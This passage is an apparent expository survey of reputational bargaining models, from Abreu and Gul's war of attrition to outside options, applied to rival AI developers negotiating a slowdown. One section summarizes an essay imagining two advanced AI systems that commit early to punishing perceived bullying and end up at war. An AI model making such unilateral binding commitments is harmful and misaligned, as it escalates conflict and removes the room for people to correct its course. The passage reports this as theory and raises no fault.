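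Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser prove that the central player never gains from having its disputes linked in this way. It loses when its reputation lies between those of its rivals, and the loss does not disappear as commitment becomes rare. If no rival has a stronger reputation than the central player, the link makes no difference. The result applies to a developer that could settle with each rival separately, so it does not cover a slowdown that works only if all three join.

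### Why the bargaining procedure does not matter

Nobody outside the companies knows how talks between rival developers would proceed. The developers might take turns making proposals, one might make most of them, or both might submit terms to a government at the same time. Abreu and Gul note that when both sides are known to be rational and have equal discount rates, a player gets 3/4 of the surplus instead of 1/2 if its rival takes three times as long to make a counter-offer. This holds even if both delays last only seconds.

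When both sides may be stationary types, the details of who can make offers and when hardly matter if offers are frequent. Abreu and Gul allow any procedure in which both players can make an offer within every short interval of time. As that interval shrinks towards zero, the probabilities of which deal is reached and when approach those in the concession game. In the example with demands of 0.6 and 0.7, player 2 would concede almost at once with a probability of about 0.53, regardless of who made more of the offers.

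The proof extends the argument about compromise offers. As long as a player keeps insisting, the probability that it is committed never falls below its prior of 5%. Myerson's result therefore holds just as strongly whenever the other player reveals that it is rational, and from then on that player can get only slightly more than it would by conceding. This makes each procedure with frequent offers very nearly a concession game, in which the players choose when to stop insisting.

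Abreu and Gul then show that these near-concession games all lead to the same outcome. They consider a series of procedures with increasingly frequent offers, and the probability that each player has stopped insisting by any given date. Any such series contains a subsequence along which these probabilities converge. In the limit, the two players cannot both be likely to give in at the same instant, because either would gain by waiting a moment longer. Without such ties, the payoffs also converge, and a plan that is nearly the best choice in each procedure is the best choice in the limit. The limit must therefore be an equilibrium of the concession game, and since that game has only one equilibrium, every series leads to it.

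The result depends on what kind of commitment is possible. Abreu and Gul give an example, credited to a referee, of a type that demands a share but will accept anything above 80% of it. Suppose player 1 may be such a type, which demands 0.6 but would accept anything above 0.48, and that a rational player 1 could get 0.5 if both sides were known to be rational. Player 2 could then offer slightly more than 0.48. The committed type would accept, while a rational player 1 would refuse and reveal that it is rational in order to get 0.5. Player 2 would no longer have to concede the full 0.6, and the procedure could matter again. A developer whose public position is tougher than its real limit would be such a type.

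Even with stationary types, the outcome can depend on which player states its demand first if each side might be committed to any of several demands. The second player can choose its demand after hearing the first player's, so Abreu and Gul do not treat the order as a minor detail of procedure, as they do the length of a pause between offers.

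## How the opening demand is chosen

In the concession game, each player starts with a given demand. But a rational developer that wants to seem committed must first choose which demand to seem committed to. It could pretend that it will never drop more than one training run, or that it will drop two but not three. Abreu and Gul let the players make this choice. Player 1 states a demand, and player 2 either accepts it or starts the concession game by stating an incompatible demand. Committed players state the demand they are committed to, while rational players can imitate any committed type.

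### Why rational players spread their demands

Suppose again that player 1 demands 0.6 and has a 5% chance of being committed to that demand, and that both players discount at 10% a year. Player 2 also has a 5% chance of being committed, but that chance is now split evenly between a type that demands 0.5 and a type that demands 0.7.

If every rational player 2 demanded 0.7, player 2's reputation after making that demand would be only 0.025/(0.025 + 0.95), or 2.6%. Player 2 would then be the weaker side and could expect 0.40. Only committed players would demand 0.5, so player 1 would take that demand as proof of commitment and, if rational, would accept it at once. A rational player 2 could then expect about 0.495 by demanding 0.5. But if every rational player 2 did that, player 1 would take 0.7 as proof of commitment instead, and demanding 0.7 would be worth about 0.69.

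Rational players therefore have to divide themselves between the two demands. If π(a) is the share of committed players who demand a, and μ(a) is the probability that a rational player imitates them, a player's reputation after demanding a is

z·π(a) / (z·π(a) + (1 − z)·μ(a))

Imitating a committed type becomes less convincing the more often rational players do it. In equilibrium, a rational player 2 demands 0.5 about 79% of the time and 0.7 about 21% of the time. Its reputation is then 3.2% after demanding 0.5 and 11% after demanding 0.7. Player 1 concedes at once with probability 0.22 if player 2 demands 0.5, but only 0.07 if it demands 0.7. Player 2's expected payoff is 0.42 with either demand.

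The greedy demand of 0.7 needs more than three times the reputation to be worth as much as a demand of 0.5, because player 1 loses less by holding out against it. That limits how many rational players can make it. If more than 21% of them demanded 0.7, it would be worth less and 0.5 would be worth more, so some would switch back. Abreu and Gul use this reasoning to show that, with any number of types on both sides, every equilibrium leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities.

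A greedy demand benefits a player with an overwhelming advantage. If player 1 becomes vastly more patient than player 2, its expected share rises to at least the demand of its greediest committed type times the probability that player 2 is rational. If that demand is 0.95 and player 2 has a 5% chance of being committed, player 1 expects at least about 0.90.

### The split when commitment is rare

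Abreu and Gul's best-known result is that delay disappears and player 1 gets r2/(r1 + r2), as in the Rubinstein split, when rational players can choose from many types and commitment becomes very unlikely on both sides.

Suppose player 1 discounts at 5% a year and player 2 at 15%, so r2/(r1 + r2) is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. If player 1 demands 0.75, its concession rate is proportional to r2(1 − a1), or 0.0375. Player 2's is proportional to r1(1 − a2), or 0.05 × (1 − a2), which is below 0.0375 whenever player 2 demands more than 0.25, the share left by player 1's demand. Any incompatible demand therefore makes player 2's reputation grow more slowly than player 1's. When commitment is rare, the player whose reputation grows more slowly almost always concedes at the start.

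Player 1 can therefore count on about 0.75. By the same argument, player 2 can count on about 0.25 by demanding 0.25. These shares add up to the whole gain, so neither player can get more and none of the gain is wasted.

This is a fair guide even when commitment is not extremely rare. If each player has a reputation of 0.1% after stating its demand, player 2 concedes at once with probability 0.90 if it demanded 0.5. If it demanded 0.3, the probability is only 0.37, but then its demand is only 0.05 more than player 1 is offering. Player 1 can expect at least 0.71 whatever player 2 demands, or at least 0.66 if the reputations are 5%.

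The result requires a rich set of types, meaning that each player can imitate a type whose demand is close to its Rubinstein share. Otherwise, a player can count only on the largest available demand below that share. If player 1 could imitate only types that demand 0.6 and 0.95, it could be sure of 0.6. With only the 0.95 type available, this argument would not guarantee it any share.

Even without a rich set of types, delay almost always vanishes as commitment becomes rare, although the split then depends on which demands are available. The exception is again a tie, as in a 1995 model by Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel that Abreu and Gul discuss. The players in that model are identical, and both imitate the least greedy type that demands more than half. If that type demands a share a of the gain, delay wastes 2a − 1 of it. Two equally patient developers who could imitate only a type that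 demands 0.95 would waste 0.9 of the gain. It therefore matters a good deal whether rivals can believe that a developer is firmly committed to moderate terms.

The two priors must also shrink at comparable rates. Player 1 may be ten times as likely as player 2 to be committed, provided this ratio stays within fixed bounds as both probabilities fall. Finally, offers must become frequent before commitment becomes rare. Under these conditions, it no longer matters which player states its demand first.

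### Becoming committed after making a demand

Abreu and Gul have to assume a set of committed types, and nobody knows what that set would be for AI developers. Kambe (1999), in *Bargaining with imperfect commitment*, avoids the problem by letting players choose their demands before anyone is committed. As Pei describes the model, both players state their demands at the same time. If the demands are compatible, the players agree at once and split anything left over. If not, each player becomes committed to its own demand with probability z, without the other player seeing whether it has, and the concession game begins.

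A demand now reveals nothing about the player making it, so its reputation starts at z however greedy the demand is. In equilibrium, the two demands add up to exactly 1, and neither player would be the stronger in a race to certainty:

r1(1 − a2)·ln z1 = r2(1 − a1)·ln z2

Since a2 = 1 − a1, the left side is r1·a1·ln z1, and solving for a1 gives

a1 = r2·ln z2 / (r1·ln z1 + r2·ln z2)

If the players are equally patient, with z1 at 0.1 and z2 at 0.01, player 1 gets 4.61/(2.30 + 4.61), or 0.67. Being ten times as likely as player 2 to become committed raises player 1's share from a half to two thirds.

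Other compatible demands would not last. If player 1 demanded 0.6 and player 2 demanded 0.4, player 1 could raise its demand to 0.65 and still be the stronger side. Player 2 would then concede at once with probability 0.48, so player 1 could expect about 0.62 instead of 0.6. If player 2 demanded 0.33 and player 1 demanded more than 0.67, player 1 would be the weaker side. It would gain nothing if it stayed flexible and would lose if it became committed, because it might then face a committed rival and never reach a deal.

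Fanning and Wolitzky print the formula with ln z1 in the numerator, which would give player 1 only a third. This appears to be a misprint, because the printed formula does not solve their own equations and, according to Kambe's abstract, the player who is more likely to be stubborn has more bargaining power.

Kambe's formula also shows why Abreu and Gul need priors that shrink at comparable rates. If the priors fall to 0.001% and 0.0001%, player 1 is still ten times as likely to be committed, but its share drops to 0.55, and it approaches 0.5 as both priors go to zero. If player 2's prior is always the square of player 1's (10% and 1%, or 1% and 0.01%), player 1's share stays at 0.67 however rare commitment becomes.

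Fanning and Wolitzky point out that Kambe's model predicts immediate agreement even when commitment is likely, whereas Abreu and Gul's does not. Players who are not yet committed have a strong reason to avoid a dispute in which they might become committed. Pei objects that players would usually know whether they are committed when they make their demands. In a working-paper version of *Optimally Stubborn*, Sanktjohanser (2022) suggests a case in which they would not know. A company might have a bad fundraising round after its manager has made a demand, and respond by limiting what the manager can concede.

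### Stubborn players who choose their demands

Political leaders often know in advance that they will not be able to back down, and choose their words accordingly. Sanktjohanser (2025), in *Optimally Stubborn*, gives the example of Theresa May, who as British prime minister set "red lines" for the Brexit negotiations. Her counterparts could not be sure how much political damage she would suffer at home if she abandoned them.

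In Sanktjohanser's model, each player privately learns whether it is rational or stubborn, and then both state their demands at the same time. A stubborn player can make any demand but can never concede afterwards. Letting stubborn players choose their demands removes the sharp prediction of Abreu and Gul's model, in which a committed player has no choices to make. When stubborn players are rare, almost any feasible payoff can occur in equilibrium.

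Suppose each player has a 10% chance of being stubborn. In one equilibrium, both rational and stubborn players sometimes demand 1/3 and sometimes 4/5. Rational players demand 4/5 about 62% of the time and stubborn players about 77% of the time, so a player's reputation, meaning the probability that it is stubborn, is 12% after demanding 4/5 and 6% after demanding 1/3. If both demand 1/3, they agree at once. If only one does, the player demanding 4/5 concedes immediately with probability 0.72. If both demand 4/5, neither concedes at the start. A rational player's expected payoff is about 0.37, less than the 0.5 each would get if both demanded half.

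If a player tries to do better with some third demand, the other player may assume that it comes from a rational player and refuse to concede, because nobody makes that demand in this equilibrium. Abreu and Gul's committed types rule out this disbelief because they make their demands whatever happens. When stubborn players can choose their demands, different expectations about which demands are serious support different equilibria, including one where everybody asks for half and agrees at once and another where everybody asks for everything and nobody ever agrees.

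Sanktjohanser studies equilibria in which two identical players follow the same plan, so the results concern how much they lose to delay, not who gets the larger share. When stubbornness is common, the possible outcomes narrow to immediate agreement or very long delay. Stubborn players would then be too likely to meet each other, and fear of being disbelieved would not stop them from making compatible demands.

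Rational and stubborn players can also make different demands, in which case the 2022 version finds that the stubborn ones ask for less. A rational player can ask for a lot because it can concede later, but a stubborn player that asks for too much gets nothing if its opponent is stubborn too. A developer that publishes modest terms may therefore be more firmly committed to them than one that publishes extreme terms.

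Of the three models, this one may best fit a developer whose chief executive knows whether the board or the government would let the company back down, when its rivals do not know. If so, predicting the outcome would require knowing which public positions the developers take seriously, as well as the priors and discount rates.

### What a player can guarantee

The results so far assume that players are in equilibrium, so each has correct beliefs about how the other will behave. Companies that have never negotiated a slowdown with each other have little experience on which to base such beliefs. Wolitzky (2012), in *Reputational Bargaining With Minimal Knowledge of Rationality*, asks what a player can be sure of if it assumes only that its opponent is rational, meaning that the opponent does what is best given some belief, which may be wrong. As in Kambe's model, players announce their demands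 and may then become committed to them. A player that becomes committed with probability z can guarantee itself

1/(1 − ln z)

against an uncommitted opponent. This is 0.25 when z is 5%, 0.30 when it is 10%, and still 0.13 when it is 0.1%.

To get this much, the player must announce a demand that rises over time to compensate it for delay. Suppose both players discount at rate r, and player 1 demands a at the start and raises this demand at rate r until it reaches 1. If player 2 accepts before then, player 1's share is worth exactly a when discounted back to the start. The remaining question is how high a can be if player 2 is to accept before the demand reaches 1.

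The worst case for player 1 is an opponent who hopes that player 1 will give up everything. When the demand has reached x, player 2 loses r(1 − x) per unit of time by waiting because its share loses value, and another r·x because the demand is rising, for a total of r. Player 2 would gain x if player 1 gave up, so it waits only if it expects player 1 to give up at a rate of at least r/x. Added up over the time until the demand reaches 1, these minimum rates come to 1/a − 1, where a is the opening demand. To keep waiting, player 2 must therefore think that the probability of player 1 insisting for that long is at most e^(−(1/a − 1)). But the probability is at least z, because a committed player always insists. The two bounds are equal at the highest safe opening demand, a = 1/(1 − ln z).

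Wolitzky's guarantee is much smaller than the shares in the equilibrium results. If two equally patient developers each have a 5% chance of becoming committed, Kambe's model gives each a half, while Wolitzky's guarantees each only a quarter and does not determine what happens to the other half.

Wolitzky's *Supplement to "Reputational Bargaining With Minimal Knowledge of Rationality"* (2012) shows that the guarantee stays the same under a stronger assumption about what the players know, in which they repeatedly rule out plans that could not be sensible given what remains possible. It also stays the same if players make frequent offers at separate moments instead of in continuous time, but it can differ when both changes are made together.

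### Where fixed demands come from

None of these models explains why anyone would be unable to concede. Fanning and Wolitzky describe an evolutionary answer that Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi published in 2003. Members of a large population meet at random and bargain. Rational players get slightly lower payoffs because their behavior is more sophisticated, so committed players never die out. Wherever a type that demands a survives, a type that demands 1 − a survives too. The modest type protects the greedy one from newcomers who demand more than a, because those newcomers can't reach a deal with the modest type. This might explain bargaining habits in a large market, but it fits AI companies poorly because there are only a handful of them and they have competed for only a few years.

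A developer may also seem committed because it has a high minimum, below which it prefers no deal. In a 2019 paper by Deepal Basak, which Fanning and Wolitzky also summarize, each player has a private minimum that is either high or low. Players with high minimums insist on them, and players with low minimums imitate them for a while before conceding, as in Abreu and Gul's war of attrition. The difference between commitment and a high minimum matters for inspections because Basak finds that fully revealing the players' minimums leads to immediate agreement, but partial information can make the outcome less efficient.

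A war of attrition can arise even without stubborn players or high minimum values. In Basak (2022), *Bargaining under Almost Complete Information*, two political leaders normally know which of them the public favors, and they agree at once on terms that reflect this. Adding a small chance that the leaders are uninformed about public opinion produces something like a war of attrition.

Agents might also deliberately rush to commit themselves. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences will give in to another agent's commitment once they can no longer change it. Each of them therefore wants to commit first, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. The outcome depends less on who commits first in time than on who learns of the other's commitment while still free to choose.

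Agents risk committing before they have thought enough, or without knowing what the other has done. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying but have slightly different ideas of what a fair demand is. When they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully, and they go to war. One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they would gain as a group by thinking longer, but each would still gain by committing early. He presents the argument tentatively and is not certain that the problem is a big one.

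The essay is about AI systems that can rewrite their own code, which lets them bind themselves more easily than a company can. But if developers did race to commit, commitment would no longer be rare, and Abreu and Gul's limit result would not apply.

AI systems could commit to a procedure for choosing a demand instead of to a fixed demand, as DiGiovanni (2026) describes in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. For example, a system might ask for everything if it can prove that the other would eventually accept, and otherwise insist on at least half. It then doesn't have to choose between making a fixed demand and giving in to whoever committed first. DiGiovanni leaves out bluffing by assuming that every commitment is fully credible and that the systems have no private information. Rival companies can't inspect each other's intentions in the way that one program might inspect another, so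 each has to consider whether the other is bluffing.

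## When types that never change their demand are enough

Almost all the committed types discussed so far make one demand and stick to it, but real negotiators are more varied. A developer might announce that its terms will get worse every month, that it will soften if its rival does, or that its offer expires at the end of the year. If rivals thought a developer might be committed to such a plan, a rational developer could imitate that commitment, and the results for stationary types might no longer hold.

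In *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, Abreu and Pearce (2007) show that, under certain conditions, adding types that change their demands over time makes no difference. They also drop Abreu and Gul's assumption that players earn nothing until they agree. That assumption doesn't fit AI developers, who keep training and selling models while they negotiate and whose actions affect each other. Abreu and Pearce give the similar example of two countries whose policies affect each other before they sign a treaty on trade or pollution.

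In the model, two players with the same discount rate r play a game in every round and collect its payoffs while they bargain. At the start of each round, each player chooses an action and states a demand. Either can accept the other's demand at any moment, which creates an enforceable contract that fixes their payoffs from then on. Each player may be committed to a plan, which can change over time and respond to the other player in complicated ways. A committed player announces its whole plan at the start, but a rational player can announce the same plan and abandon it later.

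### Nash bargaining with threats

Without committed types, almost any efficient division is possible in this model. With them, the payoffs approach a single division as commitment becomes rare. It is the outcome of a two-stage game that John Nash published in 1953, known as Nash bargaining with threats. First, each player chooses a threat, which is the action it will take if there is no agreement. The two threats together give the players disagreement payoffs d1 and d2. The players then receive the feasible payoffs u1 and u2 that maximize

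(u1 − d1)(u2 − d2)

Each player chooses its threat knowing how it will affect this division.

Wolitzky (2011), in *Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts*, uses a prisoner's dilemma that can serve as an example. Suppose that two developers can each slow down or race, with these payoffs per year (player 1's first):

| | Player 2 slows down | Player 2 races |
|---|---|---|
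| Player 1 slows down | 1, 1 | −1, 3 |
| Player 1 races | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The most they can earn together is 2 a year, and a contract can divide this differently by mixing the outcomes. Nash's formula gives each player its disagreement payoff (d1 or d2) plus half of their joint gain from agreeing, so player 1 gets 1 + (d1 − d2)/2. Player 1's best threat is the action that makes d1 − d2 largest. If player 2 slows down, racing makes this difference 4 instead of 0, and if player 2 races, racing makes it 0 instead of −4. Player 1 therefore threatens to race, and so does player 2. Their disagreement payoffs are both 0, and each gets 1.

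A threat can be worth making even if carrying it out would hurt the player who makes it. Suppose player 1 can also hire away player 2's researchers while it races, and that doing so lowers player 1's payoff by a further 0.2 a year and player 2's by a further 0.6. If player 1 threatens to do this, the disagreement payoffs are −0.2 and −0.6, and player 1's share rises to 1.2. In Fudenberg and Koh's high-risk case, a developer that races alone does worse than it would in a joint slowdown. Racing could still be its best threat if it hurt the rival even more.

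### Why a constant demand does as well as any other

In the example without poaching, the type that matches Nash's solution races and demands 1 in every round until there is a deal. It is a stationary type, which here means that neither its action nor its demand changes. Abreu and Pearce show that a rational player can secure nearly its Nash payoff by imitating this type.

Consider first an opponent that also imitates a stationary type. The players again fight a war of attrition, but each one's cost of waiting is now the difference between what the other offers and what it earns in the meantime. With 2 a year to divide, the concession rates are

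λ1 = r(2 − a1 − d2)/(a1 + a2 − 2)

λ2 = r(2 − a2 − d1)/(a1 + a2 − 2)

Suppose both players race while they wait and discount at 10% a year, and player 1 demands 1 and player 2 demands 1.5. Then λ1 is 0.2 and λ2 is 0.1, so player 1's reputation grows twice as fast. If each player has a reputation of 0.1% after stating its demand, player 2 concedes at once with probability 0.97.

Player 2 would be the weaker side if it demanded more than 1. Player 1 is racing, so it earns at least as much as player 2 while they wait, whatever player 2 does. Player 1 also offers 1, while player 2 offers less. Player 2 therefore loses more by waiting, and will wait only if player 1 concedes at a faster rate.

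Slowing down during the talks would not help player 2, because player 1 would then earn 3 a year by racing. That is more than any reasonable agreement would give player 1, so it would have no reason to settle.

By Abreu and Gul's reasoning, each player can therefore count on about 1 when commitment is rare, and these amounts add up to the full 2 available.

The same threat can decide who wins when the demands are closer together. If player 1 demands 1.2 and only races, and player 2 demands 1, the concession rates are 0.4 for player 1 and 0.5 for player 2, so player 1 is the weaker side. If player 1 also poaches researchers while it waits, the rates become 0.7 for player 1 and 0.6 for player 2, which makes player 1 the stronger side.

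A plan that changes over time complicates the war of attrition. In the original example, suppose player 1 still races and demands 1, while player 2 announces that its offer to player 1 will fall from 0.6 to 0.5 on a certain date and return to 0.6 a few years later. Just before the fall, player 1 could take 0.6. It will let that offer lapse only if player 2 might concede on the date itself, with a probability P2 that satisfies

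P2 × 1 + (1 − P2) × 0.5 = 0.6

So P2 is 0.2. If player 2 does not concede, its reputation rises by a quarter. Toughening its terms has helped it a little.

The later improvement helps player 1 more. Over the last 1.8 years before the offer returns to 0.6, player 1 does not concede, because it would rather wait for 0.6 than accept 0.5. Abreu and Pearce call this period the shadow of the better offer. A rational player 2 will wait through it only if player 1 is likely enough to accept when it ends. Player 2 gives up 1 a year by waiting, and gets 1.4 a year instead of 1 if player 1 accepts, so player 1 must accept with probability 0.5. If player 1 does not accept, its reputation doubles.

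Abreu and Pearce prove that player 1 gains more than player 2 from any such pair of changes. An offer must rise back through a range before it can fall through it again, so player 2 can't keep gaining from repeated falls. A fall that player 2 never reverses helps it only once, as a somewhat higher prior probability of commitment would. When commitment is rare, the contest lasts long enough for the faster growth of player 1's reputation to outweigh this advantage.

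A developer therefore can't expect to beat a rival that imitates the Nash type by announcing that its terms will harden or that its offer will expire. This result is for the limit as the probability of commitment approaches zero, so a one-off rise of a quarter in a developer's reputation could still matter when commitment is fairly likely. The players may also give in at different times in different equilibria, even though their payoffs are nearly the same.

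### Types that only pretend to be tough

Abreu and Pearce assume that a committed type truthfully announces at the start everything it will later do. Its rival then knows that it faces either that exact type or a rational player imitating it. Without this assumption, the rival might also face another committed type that behaves the same way for a while and then changes.

Wolitzky drops the assumption and adds a "soft" type to the prisoner's dilemma. The soft type races and demands 1, like the Nash type, but at some random time it accepts whatever non-negative offer it has. Rivals can't tell the two types apart until the soft one accepts.

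Suppose there are 19 soft types for every genuinely tough one, and that players discount at 10% a year. Wolitzky sets the soft types' behavior so that a committed player, who may be either soft or tough, concedes at an overall rate of 10% a year. A rational rival can accept the demand and get 1 a year, or it can hold out for the full 2. Holding out is worth

2 × 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 1

so the rival is willing to wait. It takes ln(20)/0.1, or about 30 years, before all the soft types have conceded and the rival is sure that it faces a tough one. Only then does it accept the demand for 1.

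A rational player that imitated the tough type would therefore get 1 a year only after 30 years, which is worth 0.05 a year today, so it would rather agree at the start to anything above 0.05. In Wolitzky's equilibrium, rational players identify themselves at the start, and they could agree on shares of 0.3 and 1.7, or on almost any other division of the 2. Making the players more patient doesn't change this, because at a discount rate of 1% a year the wait would be 300 years and the payoff would still be worth 0.05.

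Making commitment rarer does not help either. Rational players identify themselves, so a player that doesn't must be committed, and the rival only needs to consider whether that player is soft or tough. The ratio of soft to tough types determines the outcome, even if only one player in a million is committed.

Wolitzky extends this to any finite game in which the players' interests are not fully aligned, and shows that almost any efficient division that gives each player more than it could secure alone becomes possible. He stresses that the soft types must be numerous relative to the tough ones. A few would not overturn Abreu and Pearce's result, but the ratio needn't be as high as 19 to 1. With equal numbers of each, player 1's share could be anything between 0.5 and 1.5. Wolitzky's model lets rational players prove at the start that they are rational, which few companies could do. The result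 also holds without this assumption if commitment is unlikely and the players are patient.

The problem doesn't arise if every committed type is stationary. Fanning and Wolitzky note that a stationary type's first move reveals everything it will do, so it doesn't matter whether it also announces its plan truthfully. A soft type isn't stationary, because it eventually accepts less than it demanded. Anyone who models AI developers with only stationary types is therefore assuming that few committed developers would behave like soft types.

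That assumption may not hold. A company might refuse for years to slow down because of its founder's convictions, then give in after the founder leaves. Its rivals would have reason to wait for that, even if the company had truthfully described its current policy. Whether developers keep to what they announce is a separate question, which depends on their record.

### When one side's patience is unknown

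In the models so far, each player knows how patient the other is. *One-sided uncertainty and delay in reputational bargaining* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2015) returns to dividing a fixed gain of 1, but one player has one of two discount rates, and its opponent doesn't know which.

Suppose player 1 discounts at 10% a year. Player 2, if rational, discounts at 30% with probability 0.9 and at 10% with probability 0.1. Player 1 would get 3/4 if player 2 were known to be impatient and 1/2 if player 2 were known to be patient. With a rich set of stationary types and rare commitment, Abreu and colleagues find that the players agree almost at once and that player 1 gets about 1/2, as it would against a patient player 2, even though a rational player 2 is much more likely to be impatient.

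This happens because an impatient player 2 concedes before a patient one does. Suppose player 1 demands 0.6 and both kinds of player 2 demand 0.5. If nobody concedes at the start, an impatient player 2 will have conceded by about 4.6 years. The contest lasts about 14 years if player 2's reputation starts at 0.1%, and about 28 years if it starts at one in a million. As commitment becomes rarer, player 1 spends almost all of the contest facing a patient player 2. Player 1's reputation then grows at a rate of 0.4, while player 2's grows at 0.5.

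Commitment may have to be extremely rare for the outcome to get close to this limit. While player 2 might still be impatient, player 1's reputation grows at a rate of 1.2, which gives player 1 a large early lead. Under Abreu and colleagues' formula, with these demands and equal starting reputations, player 1 is the stronger side unless both reputations start below one in 100 million. If both start at 0.1%, player 2 concedes at once with probability 0.62. At more plausible chances of commitment, the outcome therefore depends heavily on how likely player 2 is to be impatient.

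Stationary types also rule out a natural way for player 2 to show that it is patient, by waiting before it makes any demand. Waiting hurts an impatient player more. But if every committed type states its demand at the start, a player that stays silent reveals that it is rational and loses its bargaining power. Abreu and colleagues therefore add committed types that may delay their first demand, so that player 2 can also delay without giving up its reputation.

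The equilibrium is still unique, but a patient player 2 now uses delay to distinguish itself from an impatient one, so reaching agreement can take substantial time even when commitment is rare. Player 1 often does much better than it would against a player 2 known to be patient. The division changes gradually with the probability that player 2 is patient, whereas with stationary types even a small chance of a patient player 2 determines the terms in the limit.

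Rivals may well be unsure how long a developer can wait, since that depends on its funding and how soon it expects a breakthrough. If so, the developer's slow response to a proposed slowdown could be an attempt to show that it can wait. A model with only stationary types would rule out that tactic by assumption.

### If agreements are not binding

Abreu and Pearce rely on enforceable contracts, which rival developers may be unable to sign. When a player offers a contract, the other player knows exactly what it will get by accepting. Without contracts, once both players have shown that they are rational, they face an ordinary repeated game, where a folk theorem can leave the division undetermined.

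In an earlier version of their paper, from 2002, Abreu and Pearce obtained Nash's division without contracts, but only by restricting what players expect to happen later. Fanning and Wolitzky report that in an unpublished 2019 manuscript they replaced contracts with a form of renegotiation-proofness. Broadly, this condition rules out plans that both players would later want to replace with another available plan.

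Suppose two developers agree that if either breaks a joint slowdown, both will race forever. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each would then get 0 a year. Both would want to return to the slowdown if they could, since each would get 1 a year, and a developer that foresaw this would not take the threat seriously. Renegotiation-proofness excludes punishments of this kind, which narrows what players can expect after they reveal that they are rational.

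The condition is weaker than enforcement by a court but still demanding for rival companies, which would have to be able to renegotiate after a breach and agree on a better plan. Abreu and Pearce's other published work on the question doesn't remove the need for contracts. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (2015) reaches the same division by a different argument, but again for repeated games with contracts. Pearce and Stacchetti, in *Relational Contracts*, ask which agreements are credible, and which threatened punishments would survive attempts at renegotiation, when the parties rely partly on implicit understandings.

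### Where stationary types can be relied on

A model of two developers could safely use only stationary types if each developer knew how patient the other was, a deal would bind them both, and their circumstances stayed the same while they bargained, with no deadline. Commitment would also have to be rare on both sides, and neither developer could be vastly more likely to be committed than the other. Each would need some chance of being committed to its Nash demand and threat, and any soft types would have to be few compared with the tough ones.

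How much each of these conditions matters depends on the prediction. If only the developers' patience is in doubt, the prediction of immediate agreement is the least reliable, because a patient developer may delay to prove that it is patient. If soft types are common, the predicted division is unreliable too. A developer could then imitate the Nash type perfectly and still not get that type's share, because its rival would be waiting for it to turn out to be soft.

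## Outside options, deadlines and the risk of disaster

In the war of attrition, a player can only hold out or concede, and nothing limits how long the contest lasts. A developer bargaining over a slowdown could also leave the talks for a different partner or ask a government to step in. The developers might run out of time, or a disaster might end the contest for both. Each of these possibilities changes what a player gains by seeming committed, and an attractive outside option can remove that gain.

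### Walking away

Suppose two equally patient developers would each get 0.5 if everyone knew they were rational, but each might be committed to demanding 0.7, which leaves the other 0.3. Suppose also that either can end the talks, after which each makes a separate deal with someone else worth 0.4. A rational developer will never accept 0.3, even if it is certain its rival is committed, because it can get 0.4 by leaving. So a developer that imitates the committed type can never win 0.7. If it keeps insisting, its rival leaves and both get 0.4.

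Admitting to being rational also becomes safer. Without an outside option, a developer that admitted it would get little more than the 0.3 its rival offers, but one that can leave for 0.4 has no reason to accept so little. Both developers therefore do best to admit at once that they are rational, and they split the gain evenly.

Compte and Jehiel (2002), in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, prove this result. If v1 is the share player 1 would get if everyone knew both players were rational, and w1 is the value of its outside option, the condition for player 1 is

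a1 > v1 > w1 > 1 − a2

and the same must hold for player 2 with the numbers swapped. In the example this is 0.7 > 0.5 > 0.4 > 0.3. There is then only one equilibrium, and in it each rational player reveals itself as soon as possible. Compte and Jehiel reach a similar conclusion when only one side has an outside option, or when the option may become available only later. If leaving were worth only 0.2, a rational developer would rather accept 0.3 than leave, and imitation would pay again.

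Fanning and Wolitzky reply that the result depends on the committed types being greedy. Suppose each developer might instead be committed to demanding 0.55. That gives its rival 0.45, more than the 0.4 it would get by leaving, so a rational rival would eventually concede. When many committed types are possible but commitment is rare, the two demands add up to 1, so each player is offered what it demands. Outside options then make much less difference.

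The tough type offers its rival almost nothing, so even a poor outside option is better than conceding to it. A developer therefore gains little by pretending it will never slow down if its rival has an outside option. But if a slowdown works only when every leading developer joins, the rival's only alternative is to keep racing, which it already does while the two sides hold out.

In *Outside options, reputations, and the partial success of the Coase conjecture*, Fanning (2022) includes generous committed types in a model of a buyer and a seller, and finds that rational players always imitate committed types despite the buyer's outside option. If the seller knows that the good is worth v to the buyer and the outside option is worth w, the price approaches the smaller of v/2 and v − w as committed types become rare. With v = 1 and w = 0.3, the limiting price is 0.5, the same as without an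 outside option. With w = 0.6, it falls to 0.4, which is just low enough to keep the buyer from leaving.

Deals can fail when the seller doesn't know how good the buyer's alternative is. If the buyer's outside option is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, the seller charges about 0.5, and the half of buyers with better alternatives leave at once. A lower price would have left both sides better off. Similarly, a developer might reject a reasonable proposal for a slowdown because its rival underestimated the developer's alternatives, even if neither was stubborn.

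### When the alternative is another negotiation

The value of walking away may depend on how the next negotiation would go. Fanning and Wolitzky summarize a model by Alp Atakan and Mehmet Ekmekci in which firms and workers enter a market, meet in random pairs and bargain over a gain of 1. Each may be committed to a fixed demand. If a committed player becomes convinced that its opponent is also committed, it returns to the market to find another partner.

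Suppose firms demand 0.6 and workers demand 0.7. If players can find a new partner almost immediately, and firms and workers enter the market at the same rate, nobody concedes at the start of a negotiation. If workers sometimes conceded at the start, a firm could expect more than 0.3 from each new worker it met. It would then look for a new worker rather than accept 0.3 from a stubborn one, so workers would gain nothing by holding out.

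Without initial concessions, a firm can expect only 0.3 and a worker only 0.4. Together they get 0.7, or 2 − a1 − a2, and waste the other 0.3. This remains true however rare commitment is, whereas two isolated players with the same demands would waste almost nothing if commitment were very rare. Fanning and Wolitzky note that nobody knows whether a richer set of types would reduce the waste. The model also depends on a steady supply of new partners, which a handful of AI developers do not have.

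### Deadlines

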